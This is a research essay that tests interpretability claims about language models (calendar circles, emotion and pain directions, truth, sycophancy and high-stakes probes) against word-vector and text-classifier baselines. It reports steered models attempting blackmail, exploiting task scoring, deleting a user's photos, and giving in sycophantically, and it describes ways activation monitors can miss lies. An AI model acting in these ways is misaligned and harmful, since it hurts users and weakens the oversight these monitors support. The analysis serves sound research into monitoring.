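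The same account applies to word embeddings, so anyone who counts the circle alone as a concept of the year must accept that word embeddings have that concept too. Since the circle can be derived from co-occurrence, its presence doesn't show that the model learned anything more, or that it developed the circle in order to calculate with it. Nava and Wyart go further, writing that such organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". This is well supported for word2vec. For Gemma, they have shown only that co-occurrence would be enough, so usefulness may also have played a part.

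A periodic pattern in a model's number vectors may not show that the model has learned a concept. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns repeating every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 in all the trained models they examined. The same patterns were present in the raw frequencies of the numbers in the training text.

Fu and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict each number's last digit. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85 and word2vec scored 29 after training on the same text. An LSTM scored about 0, although its pattern at period 10 was stronger than the transformer's. When they replaced every number in the text with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared overall, the transformer's patterns remained but its probe score fell to chance.

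So the same visible pattern can come with a lot of usable information or none. The transformer also learned much more from the text than word2vec did, which is a reason not to equate learning from co-occurrence with being as simple as word2vec. Fu and colleagues have not tested whether months and weekdays behave the same way.

### Month arithmetic

The best evidence that a model uses its circles comes from questions such as "Four months from January is". Engels and colleagues asked every such question for durations of up to a year, and the equivalent questions about weekdays:

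| Model | Months correct, of 144 | Weekdays correct, of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 143 | 29 |
| Mistral 7B | 125 | 31 |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 8 |

Random guessing would get about 12 right for months and 7 for days. GPT-2 has the circles but apparently can't use them for this task, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the task.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues moved the activation at the starting month or day to another month's or day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a question about the other month or day. These models therefore use the circle, or at least the plane it lies in, to identify the starting month or day. This doesn't show that they add four months by moving a third of the way around the circle.

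Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of these models, calculates six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February.

To show this, they trained a method to find the small part of an activation that holds a given quantity, and copied that part between prompts. When they copied it from month questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the predicted number, such as 14, in over 60% of cases and never named a month. The 60% figure includes answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, which the model sometimes gave for unclear reasons. Copying from "6+8=" into a month question produced February about as reliably as the model normally answers month questions.

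The intermediate result also distinguishes 9 from 21, which a position on a circle of twelve months couldn't do because both correspond to September. The sum appears at layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. Within a single cycle, most of the model's mistakes came on questions that run past its end, such as two months after December, although addition on a circle should be no harder there.

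They traced much of the calculation to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Switching these off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. The 28 included the neurons that mattered for months and weekdays.

The two sets of results are compatible. A model can read the starting month from one circle, do the sum in another form, and then place the answer on a circle. The model would then be using the circle to represent which month it is, but the circle's order would contribute little to the arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues tested only one model and only questions that count forwards, so the order may matter more in other models or tasks.

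### The space between the days

If the weekday circle represents time, points between Monday and Tuesday should correspond to times between those days. Engels and colleagues found a hint of this in Mistral 7B, where the phrase "very late on Monday" moved the activation for Monday slightly towards Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that it represents the time of day. Clock times moved a day around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. The researchers also had the model predict the hour a train leaves. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push off the circle, along the direction that separates late from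 early, changed it by one to two hours.

Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gaps between days on the circle either. Activations mostly moved from one day straight towards the centre, rather than around the circle towards the other day. In about 33,000 excerpts of web text, the days formed seven clusters after Gupta and colleagues subtracted the shift that each context gives to all seven.

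An experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues had seemed to show the opposite, because moving an activation around the circle changed the model's output smoothly. Gupta and colleagues found that the change is smooth only when the activation is moved in layers near the output. When they moved it in layer 2, the output changed little near each day but rapidly between days. They warn that nobody fully understands why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others, which limits how much this result can show.

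Seven separate states in calendar order are about what co-occurrence would produce, because the derivation determines where the seven weekday words go but not what lies between them. Months could be different, because when Karkada and colleagues treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates traced a smooth closed curve. But those were word embeddings, and Gupta and colleagues tested only weekdays. Testing whether a language model uses the positions between months would require the same kind of intervention, with the model predicting the day of the month instead of the hour.

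## Emotion and pain directions compared with averaged word vectors

What word statistics can explain is more contentious when the concept is a feeling, because researchers cite findings about emotion and pain in models when they debate whether AI systems could have welfare. *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reported directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) reported a direction for pain in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Barenholtz repeated parts of both analyses with averaged word vectors, as he had done for places and dates, and the vectors again recovered much of the result.

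### Directions built from averages

Both studies used a difference of means. The researchers average the activations for texts that have the property and subtract the average for a set of comparison texts:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{target}} - \bar{h}_{\text{comparison}}.$$

They then remove from $v$ the main directions in which the control sentences (for pain) or neutral dialogues (for emotion) vary, which together account for up to half of that variance. A new text's score is the dot product of its activation with what remains of $v$. This method leaves less room for memorising than fitting a probe by regression does. But $v$ picks up anything that differs on average between the two sets of texts, including their vocabulary.

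Hollowell (2026) reports in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, or 205,200 in all. The prompt was the main safeguard against a lexical explanation. It forbade the emotion's name and any direct synonym, and the stories had to convey the feeling through things like actions and dialogue.

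Tagliabue and colleagues relied more on their choice of comparison texts. They wrote 100 descriptions of pain, which they define broadly to include grief and humiliation, and 100 controls. Some controls were neutral, and others described fear, anger, bad news or painless bodily sensations. Every description ended with "I feel:". They wrote one set freely and another from templates in which only one or two key words changed.

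### What remains when a word is banned

With averaged word vectors, a direction amounts to a list of word scores. If a text's words have the vectors $w_1, \ldots, w_n$, its score is

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\right) \cdot v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w_i \cdot v),$$

which is the average of a fixed score for each word. Even words that never appeared in the training stories get sensible scores, because words with similar company have similar vectors.

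Sofroniew and colleagues' example of a desperate character is a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife. Barenholtz points out that many of the words in such a story often appear near "desperate" in ordinary text. Banning "desperate" therefore removes only one of many high-scoring words.

The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions from an independent replication. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, had generated them with the same prompt. On topics he left out when building the directions, word vectors distinguished each emotion from the other eleven with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. They identified the right emotion out of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common one. Directions built without stories, from only the vectors of the emotion words, still reached an AUC of 0.75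 to 0.80.

This is good evidence that the ban doesn't rule out a lexical explanation, but it doesn't test Claude. A small model may rely more on stock situations than Claude does, which would make its stories easier to classify by vocabulary. Barenholtz also didn't run a language model on these stories, so the result doesn't show how much better a model's activations would do.

The same thing happens with text that people wrote. On Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, word vectors had an average AUC of 0.79 to 0.82. Removing every comment that contained any of 244 emotion words or their related forms lowered the average by only about 0.01.

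In *AIPsy-Affect*, Keeman (2026) tried to control the situation as well as the words. The collection pairs 192 emotional stories, none of which names its emotion, with neutral versions that keep the characters and setting. In one emotional story, a man discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by 4%.

A sentiment tool that adds up word scores rates a random emotional story as more negative than a random neutral one about 69% of the time. Words such as "death" and "wrong" lower its score. The tool is very poor at identifying the emotion, since its median score was negative for stories of amazement and slightly positive for stories of rage. Keeman's checks did not include averaged word vectors, which would be a harder baseline to beat.

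### The arrangement of the emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues also reported that Claude's emotion vectors are arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions. The vectors' strongest component had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is), and the second strongest had one of 0.66 with arousal (how activated an emotion makes people).

Hollowell repeated this on a version of Gemma 2 27B that had not been trained as an assistant, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The correlations were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. Hollowell then averaged Gemma's token embeddings over the same stories, without running any of its layers, and got 0.48 for valence and 0.18 for arousal. The embeddings alone therefore gave about two thirds of the valence correlation.

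Hollowell concludes that the network has to build its own representation of arousal. That may be too strong, because 0.18 is the correlation for the second component only. Earlier studies recovered human ratings of arousal from static word vectors, although arousal wasn't among the vectors' strongest components. A regression trained to predict arousal from the averaged embeddings would be a fairer test.

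The arousal result is also fragile. In Gemma it holds only in the later layers and with all 171 emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) studied two smaller models and found that the result depended on which model wrote the stories. The highest correlations were 0.17 and 0.21 using stories by one model, and 0.45 and 0.41 using stories by the other.

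### Pain against its controls

For pain, Barenholtz could use the original sentences. These are AUCs on sentences left out when building the direction:

| Representation | Free sentences | Template sentences | Pain against intense positive experiences | Pain against everyday statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords and other surface features | 0.73 | 0.67 | – | – |
| GloVe | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
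| word2vec | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| fastText | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 25 language models | 0.91–1.00 | 0.85–0.94 | Separate in every model | Separate in every model |

The features in the first row come from an independent review, which concluded that word choice did not explain the separation of pain from its controls. That conclusion was premature, because word vectors close about half of the gap between those features and the language models.

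The language models outperform averaged word vectors most clearly on intense positive experiences. The word vectors' pain direction apparently also responds to strong experiences other than pain, while every language model distinguished these from pain.

Tagliabue and colleagues wrote sentences about injuries that don't hurt, to check that the direction tracks pain rather than injury. These sentences scored well below painful ones in both the language models and the averaged word vectors, so the control was easier to pass than it looked. An average of word vectors can't capture how a negation changes a sentence's meaning, so presumably the wording of these sentences was different enough to separate them from the painful ones.

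*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) found that a probe on Gemma-2-9B-it separates pain from pleasure with an AUC of 1.00, starting in the first layers. A bag-of-words baseline scored 0.26, or 0.74 with its predictions reversed. The probe's lead is large, but the first layers have done little processing of context, so the probe may still rely on simple features of the wording.

### How the comparison set can make a direction look specific

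A pain direction might represent distress in general rather than pain specifically. The first evidence against this was its low cosine similarity with the directions for fear and negative emotion, but that similarity depends heavily on the comparison texts.

Suppose activations have three coordinates, for distress, pain and fear. A neutral sentence is (0, 0, 0), a painful one is (1, 1, 0) and a frightening one is (1, 0, 1). Subtracting the neutral sentence from each of the others gives pain and fear directions with a cosine of 0.5, because both include distress.

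If the control group is instead half neutral and half frightening, its average is (0.5, 0, 0.5). The pain direction then becomes (0.5, 1, −0.5), and its cosine with the fear direction is 0. Pain now looks unrelated to fear, although the sentences are the same as before.

Tagliabue and colleagues pointed this out themselves in the second version of their paper. The table compares the language models' average cosines with the range for Barenholtz's three kinds of word vectors:

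| How the directions were built | Pain and fear: language models | Pain and fear: word vectors | Pain and negative emotion: language models | Pain and negative emotion: word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain against all controls, others against neutral | 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.23 |
| All against neutral | 0.58 | 0.54 to 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| All against all controls | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.10 |

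The word vectors give results close to those of the language models, so neither the large overlap nor the small one is evidence of anything beyond word associations. The two methods differ on sadness, whose cosine with pain is 0.38 in the language models but only 0.10 to 0.19 in the word vectors.

### Changing the target of an insult

In the October version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues tested word vectors and got nearly the same AUCs as Barenholtz on the free sentences. They replied that telling two sets of sentences apart is the easy part, and that word vectors lack the pain axis's other properties. For example, the directions from the free and the template sentences have an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in the language models but 0.14 to 0.30 in the word vectors.

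The main example is a set of 420 short conversations. In some, the user mistreats the model by insulting it or dismissing its work, and in others the user describes their own suffering. In the language models, the conversations with mistreatment scored 1.03 standard deviations higher on the pain axis than those about the user's suffering. In the word vectors, the difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30.

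Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that correlations between words can't account for this. But they have ruled out only averaged vectors, which discard word order and don't record who is speaking to whom. Barenholtz presents his results as a lower bound on what word associations can do.

A more direct test keeps the words almost the same and changes the target. Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote insults so that users aimed them at themselves, as in "I'm an idiot" instead of "You're an idiot". These are the average scores on the pain axis, in standard deviations:

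| Kind of message | Aimed at the model | Aimed at the user |
|---|---|---|
| Anger and insults | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Denials of personhood | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Harsh criticism | 0.25 | −0.15 |

The score fell in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the kind of message. The word "you" alone doesn't explain the high scores, because praise and kindness aimed at the model averaged −0.03.

A simple sum of word scores could still fit these numbers if "you" scored higher than "I" and insults scored higher than praise. Users who praise themselves should then score very low, around −0.56. Tagliabue and colleagues did not report that combination, but it would be easy to add.

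It is also unclear whose pain the axis represents. Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles so that the assistant insulted the user, then read the activations where the user was about to reply. The difference was still 0.98, so the axis may follow whoever speaks next. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) found the pattern of self-directed harm in some early and middle layers of three models, but results in the late layers contradicted it.

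### Graded scenarios and matched frequency

Sofroniew and colleagues also used graded scenarios, in which one quantity changes and the wording stays nearly constant. Barenholtz says that averaged word vectors can't be used to test these. Two invented sentences show why:

- The ambulance will arrive in 5 minutes.
- The bomb will explode in 5 minutes.

Changing 5 to 50 makes the first sentence more frightening and the second less so. Each sentence has seven words, so the change moves both averaged word vectors by the same amount, $(w_{50} - w_5)/7$. A fear score based on averaged vectors must therefore rise in both or fall in both. If a model's fear score rises in one and falls in the other, the model must be combining the number with the rest of the sentence. A single scenario is weaker evidence, because the score might depend only on the size of the number.

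Another approach is to control for frequency statistically, as Hu and colleagues did in their study of properties such as tigers' stripes and cars' radios. People rated 208 statements on a scale from −3 (false) to 3 (true). "Airplanes have wings" scored 2.9, and still scored 2.6 when the question was whether airplanes have wings because they are airplanes. The same change lowered the rating for having passengers from 1.8 to 0.6. The size of the drop shows which properties people see as part of what a thing is.

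GPT-4 drew this distinction much better than earlier models, but the comparison isn't quite fair to the oldest ones. Hu and colleagues tested BERT, GPT-2 and four similar models by the cosine between a word's vector and a property's vector, whereas they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to give ratings. The improvement from GPT-3.5, which barely succeeded, to GPT-4 is more convincing because both answered the same questions. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the study doesn't show what current models can do. The study also examined only GPT-4's answers, so it gives no evidence about how GPT-4 represents the distinction internally.

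### What steering adds

Word vectors don't generate text, so they can't reproduce the effects of steering. According to van der Ben and colleagues' summary of the Anthropic study, adding emotion vectors to Claude's activations changed its preferences and made it more likely to attempt blackmail or to exploit flaws in how a task was scored.

Tagliabue and colleagues steered Qwen 2.5 32B with the pain direction and made it choose between two buttons. They had first fine-tuned it to stop denying that it has feelings. The table shows how often it chose the button that deletes a user's poems and the photos of their children:

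| Other button | No steering | Random direction | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Turns on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Deletes the user's spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |

The lamp gives the clearest evidence that pain differs from sadness. Ferrara found that, both with and without the fine-tuning, the model deleted the photos at least 80% of the time when steered with pain, but at most 29% of the time when steered with sadness.

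It is less clear what the choices mean. Tagliabue and colleagues asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, and on 52% of prompts the steered model answered both questions with the harmful button. Its choices therefore don't seem to show a preference for harm. The steered model also pressed a harmless button for relieving its pain less often than the unsteered model did (56% against 86%).

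The effect also depends on steering strength. Steering at half strength did little, and at one and a half times the strength, some choices depended on which button came first. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that an apparent increase in steerability with model size disappeared when the steering strength was chosen on held-out data, although the concepts could still be steered.

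There is little evidence that the models use the pain direction in this way without steering. Insults raise the pain score, but in 140 conversations in which users mistreated the unsteered model, it never chose the harmful button in 560 choices. Deleting the pain directions did not visibly change how 24 of the 25 models replied to such conversations, but this second result is weak evidence because the models rarely expressed distress there even with the directions intact.

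Steering doesn't necessarily rule out a lexical explanation either. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that emotion steering works by changing the probabilities of particular words, such as those that begin a refusal. This can't easily explain the button choices, because the buttons had arbitrary names such as "guitar" and "piano". But the steered model might choose whichever description contains more distressing words, which would be consistent with it naming the same button as both better and worse.

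"Worthlessness" may describe the direction better than "pain". The word "pain" or "hurt" appeared in about 10% of the texts that Tagliabue and colleagues' steered chat models wrote, and most of the other distress was about failure and worthlessness. In Ferrara's experiments, none of 160 completions contained a word for physical pain, and Qwen2.5-32B never named the injected state as pain in 2,880 trials. Yet the direction clearly affects behaviour and carries information. A linear probe could distinguish the pain and sadness conditions almost perfectly from the models' activations.

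## Truth, sycophancy and high-stakes probes compared with text classifiers

Probes can also serve as monitors that flag a model's lies or dangerous requests during a conversation. They need little extra computation, because the model computes its activations anyway. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that their probe did about as well as medium-sized language models at such a task, with about a millionth of the computation. But a monitor has to work on conversations unlike its training data. If a probe only picks up vocabulary, an ordinary text classifier could do the same job. Such a probe may fail when the vocabulary changes, and neither it nor the classifier would catch a lie worded exactly like an honest answer.

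### Evidence for a truth direction

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) looked for a direction in the activations of Llama-2 models that separates true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark used fixed templates to write sets of simple statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and recorded the activation at the end of each statement. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the true and false statements separated clearly along the top two principal components of these activations.

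A classifier that adds up word scores can't separate true statements from false ones when the same words appear equally often in both. For example, "Paris is in France" and "Tokyo is in Japan" are true, while "Paris is in Japan" and "Tokyo is in France" are false. Each name appears once in a true statement and once in a false one. Whatever score each word has, the scores of the two true statements add up to the same total as those of the two false ones, so both true statements can't rank above both false ones. A linear probe on averaged static word vectors fails for the same reason.

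Word association is harder to rule out. "Paris" occurs near "France" far more often than near "Japan", so the model might represent only that the two names often appear together, or that the sentence is probable text.

Adding the word "not" to statements separates truth from these explanations. Llama-2-70b assigns France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and the log probability that the model assigns to the text was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. For statements about Spanish vocabulary, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89. A probe that had learned only probability from plain statements should therefore tend to get the negated ones backwards. Marks and Tegmark also built a dataset of nonfactual text that ends in either the most likely or the hundredth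 most likely next token, to compare truth probes with a probe trained on probability alone.

"The Geometry of Truth" reports that probes trained on one dataset generalised to others with different topics and sentence structures. Intervening on the activations made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Directions found by a difference of means generalised as well as those from other probing methods, and intervening along them had more effect on the output.

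The truth direction is less unified in smaller models and earlier layers. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", while in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated along the same direction for both. In the smallest model, these statements clustered by surface features such as the presence of "eighty". Within the 13-billion model, the directions for plain and negated statements about cities were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models represent increasingly general properties as they grow, with something like "close association" coming before truth.

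### Objections to truth probes

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, by Levinstein and Herrmann, showed that truth probes built by Azaria and Mitchell did not generalise to statements containing "not". A probe that had learned association would fail in this way. To address this, Marks and Tegmark trained some of their probes on statements together with their negations, so that association no longer reliably predicted the label.

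A different problem affects methods that search for truth without labels. Such methods are attractive because people may not know which of a model's statements are true, or what the model itself takes to be true. The best known is contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No", and trains a probe $p$ to minimise

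$$\big[p(x^+) + p(x^-) - 1\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities of the two answers add up to one, and the second is zero when the probe gives one of the answers a zero probability of being true. Researchers hoped that few things in a model besides its knowledge would meet both conditions.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can score perfectly on the CCS measure by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. Suppose a probe gives 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text for questions longer than ten words, and does the reverse for all others. Both terms of the CCS loss are then zero for every question, even though the probe tracks only question length. The proof shows that such solutions exist, but not that training finds them.

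So they also tested what training finds. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of CCS and two other unsupervised methods on the reviews fell to 50%. The other two methods separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and so did CCS from many of its random starting points, often with 100% accuracy.

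Real data would rarely contain anything so blatant. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character's view, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and the methods learned to predict Alice's opinion. In another, the prompt described Alice's general position without giving her opinion of any particular text. Nearly half of the CCS probes learned to predict her opinion on the texts where that position affected it. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have similar trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from the beliefs of a character it is simulating.

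Despite these results, the model may still represent the right answer. In plots of its activations, positive and negative reviews were still separate, though less prominently than "Banana" and "Shed". Training the probe on labels would solve that problem, but the probe could still find a different property that always agrees with the labels. Marks and Tegmark deliberately used uncontroversial statements, for which being true and being generally accepted are almost the same thing. Common misconceptions would better test which of the two a probe has found.

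### Why a model might learn to track truth

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why predicting text would lead a model to represent truth. According to its Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a page says that the moon landing was a hoax, its next claim is more likely than usual to be false. A model that keeps track of whether the earlier claims are true can therefore predict the next one better.

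Their evidence from real text is thin. In 2,913 news articles, annotators labelled about 2% of event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as they would be if the labels were independent. But the labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a meeting did not take place counts as "false". The result may mostly show that events reported as not happening tend to appear in the same articles.

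The theory is more convincing. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can use the first attribute to judge how far to trust its memory for the second. With many possible attributes, this saves an average of

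$$-\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits on the second attribute. That is 1 bit if half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

When 99% of training sequences were true, a sequence's truth carried only 0.08 bits of information, but a linear probe could still eventually detect it in a one-layer model. The model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 training batches, but for thousands of batches afterwards it was just as confident following a false statement as following a true one. The probe began to work after about 7,500 batches, at roughly the point where the model became less confident following a false statement.

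A simplified version of the network shows how it computes truth. The layer takes the difference between what it has memorised about the subject and the attribute that appears in the text. The two largely cancel if the text gives Paris as the capital of France, which leaves a shorter vector than if it gives Rome. The network then rescales all vectors to the same length, which turns the difference in length into a direction that a linear probe can read. Before this rescaling, probes on the trained one-layer model did no better than always guessing the more common class.

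No single word shows whether a statement is true here, because the same attribute can be right for one subject and wrong for another. The model learned to track truth from the correlation between the truth of one statement and the truth of the next. Truth is a hidden variable that the model inferred from the statistics of text, like the seasons behind the circle of months.

Real models behave in some of the ways the hypothesis predicts. In sentences about which language someone speaks, Llama-3-8B gave the correct language about 4.6 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. Moving its activations towards the average for true statements tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues don't claim that Llama uses the same mechanism as their toy model. They also define a true attribute as the one that usually follows the subject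 in the training data, so the model could equally be representing agreement with what most text says.

### High-stakes messages on new datasets

The word-score argument about Paris and Tokyo works only because each name appears equally often in true and false statements. Few monitoring datasets are balanced this way, so researchers have to run a text classifier to find out how well the words alone predict the label.

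McKenzie and colleagues compared a probe with a text classifier at detecting "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's response could lead to serious harm. They trained the probe on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, using messages written by GPT-4o, and tested it on six other datasets that included medical notes and requests for harmful help. The probe, which weights each token by a learned measure of its importance, had an average AUC of 0.916 on these datasets. The text classifier was a support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, trained on TF-IDF scores from the same messages. It did significantly worse on the six datasets.

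This is fairly good evidence that the probe uses more than a list of words, but the baseline had two disadvantages. First, GPT-4o's early training messages relied too much on particular words, such as "minor" or "trivial", so McKenzie and colleagues removed messages that a bag-of-words classifier could sort too easily. This was sensible for training a robust probe, but it also removed examples from which a word-based classifier could have learned. Second, TF-IDF has no score for a word absent from the training messages. If those messages mention a "wound" and a new one mentions a "laceration", the classifier ignores the new word, while averaged word vectors would place the two close together.

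The probe responds to individual words. It flagged a harmless message about collecting a food order through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but stopped flagging it when McKenzie and colleagues deleted "emergency". It also had trouble with unethical requests phrased in ethical language, such as one for "responsible money laundering". With false alarms limited to 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

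### Sycophancy in the wording of the reply

Text classifiers come much closer to matching probes when the words of a reply nearly define the property. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied sycophancy in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. Sycophancy here means that a model abandons its position because the user objects. In each conversation, the user makes a false claim or gives a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees, and the user pushes back with a phrase such as "No, that's not right." The assistant then either gives in or keeps its position.

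Baez and colleagues trained probes on the activation at the end of the model's reply and a TF-IDF classifier on the text of the replies. They also tested whether a probe trained on one kind of sycophancy could detect the other. These are the AUCs:

| Model and kind of sycophancy | Probe | TF-IDF | Probe trained on the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, facts | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-3-12B, opinions | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
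| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinions | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.61 |

Gemma's sycophantic replies tend to be recognizable from their wording. One begins, "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" The probe is applied after the model has processed those words, so a score of 0.98 is little evidence that it detects anything beyond them. The probe's lead over the TF-IDF classifier is larger on Llama, especially for opinions. Baez and colleagues cautiously conclude that the activations, particularly Llama's, contain at least a little information that the TF-IDF classifier can't recover.

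They also interpret the last column as showing that Gemma represents the two kinds of sycophancy in much the same way and Llama doesn't. The steering results support this. In Gemma, the directions for the two kinds had a cosine of 0.84, and steering along either one strongly changed both kinds. In Llama, the cosine was −0.11 and steering across kinds was much weaker. But Gemma may also use the same stock apologies in both situations, while Llama may word its apologies differently in each. Baez and colleagues report TF-IDF scores only for the kind of sycophancy the classifier trained on. Testing it on the other kind would show how much of the difference between the models comes from phrasing.

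### Probes before and after a model reasons

The text given to a baseline determines what it can rule out. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. They trained probes to predict its decision before and after it wrote out its reasoning. They also trained a TF-IDF classifier on the conversation alone.

Before the reasoning, the probe had an AUC of 0.664 and the text classifier 0.631, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in either score. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976. Mendi and Bent take this rise as a sign that the model forms its decision while reasoning. The rise came late, since the probe was still close to the text baseline three quarters of the way through the reasoning.

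However, the reasoning may state the decision near its end, and the baseline was not given the reasoning. Mendi and Bent discuss this problem for a related probe, which predicts the reason the model gives for speaking. They warn that a probe applied after the reasoning may recover text the model has just written. A TF-IDF classifier trained on the same reasoning would be a fairer comparison for the 0.976.

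A version of the model fine-tuned to answer immediately avoids the problem. A probe on its activations predicted its decision with an AUC of 0.997 before the model had written anything, compared with 0.621 from word counts in the text. The activations clearly contained information about the decision that the word counts lacked, though this is unsurprising when the model is about to output that decision.

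### What a fair comparison requires

When training and test examples come from the same dataset, a probe and a text classifier can both rely on the habits of whoever wrote it. If they score equally well, the probe may still have learned something more general, but results on that dataset can't show it. If the probe scores slightly higher, it may only have better information about words, such as which ones are synonyms.

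New datasets make a stronger test because many of those habits change. For example, a probe that Mendi and Bent trained on short excerpts performed near chance on complete conversations, even though both contained the same kind of decision. Researchers should also test the text classifier on the new dataset, as McKenzie and colleagues did, and make a serious effort to get it to perform well.

Braun (2026) tries to make that requirement precise in *Excess Separability*, which covers tests for whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. In these tests, a probe tries to separate the suspected questions from ones the model has never seen. But the two sets often differ in wording too. For example, if the unseen questions are newer, a classifier that never uses the model can tell them apart by topic and style.

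Braun therefore compares the probe with a surface classifier that combines several kinds of information:

- the average of the model's token embeddings
- patterns of three to five characters
- length, punctuation and similar counts
- how predictable a different language model finds the text

The excess separability at a layer is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of a surface classifier that uses the combined surface information. This is a much stricter test than checking whether the probe beats TF-IDF alone.

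Subtracting the two accuracies turned out to be unreliable. In simulations where the model had seen none of the questions, Braun increased the number of surface features from 96 to 1,200. The surface classifier's accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, because more features are harder to fit with the same amount of data. A test based on the largest excess at any layer then gave a false alarm 99% of the time instead of 3%. The surface classifier with the most features isn't necessarily the strongest, so it's better to try several and keep the one that does best on held-out data. McKenzie and colleagues similarly tried several word-based classifiers.

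Braun replaced the subtraction with a comparison between layers. Give each layer a weight $w_\ell$, with weights that add up to zero. The surface classifier's accuracy $B$ then cancels out:

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell (A_\ell - B) = \sum_\ell w_\ell A_\ell,$$

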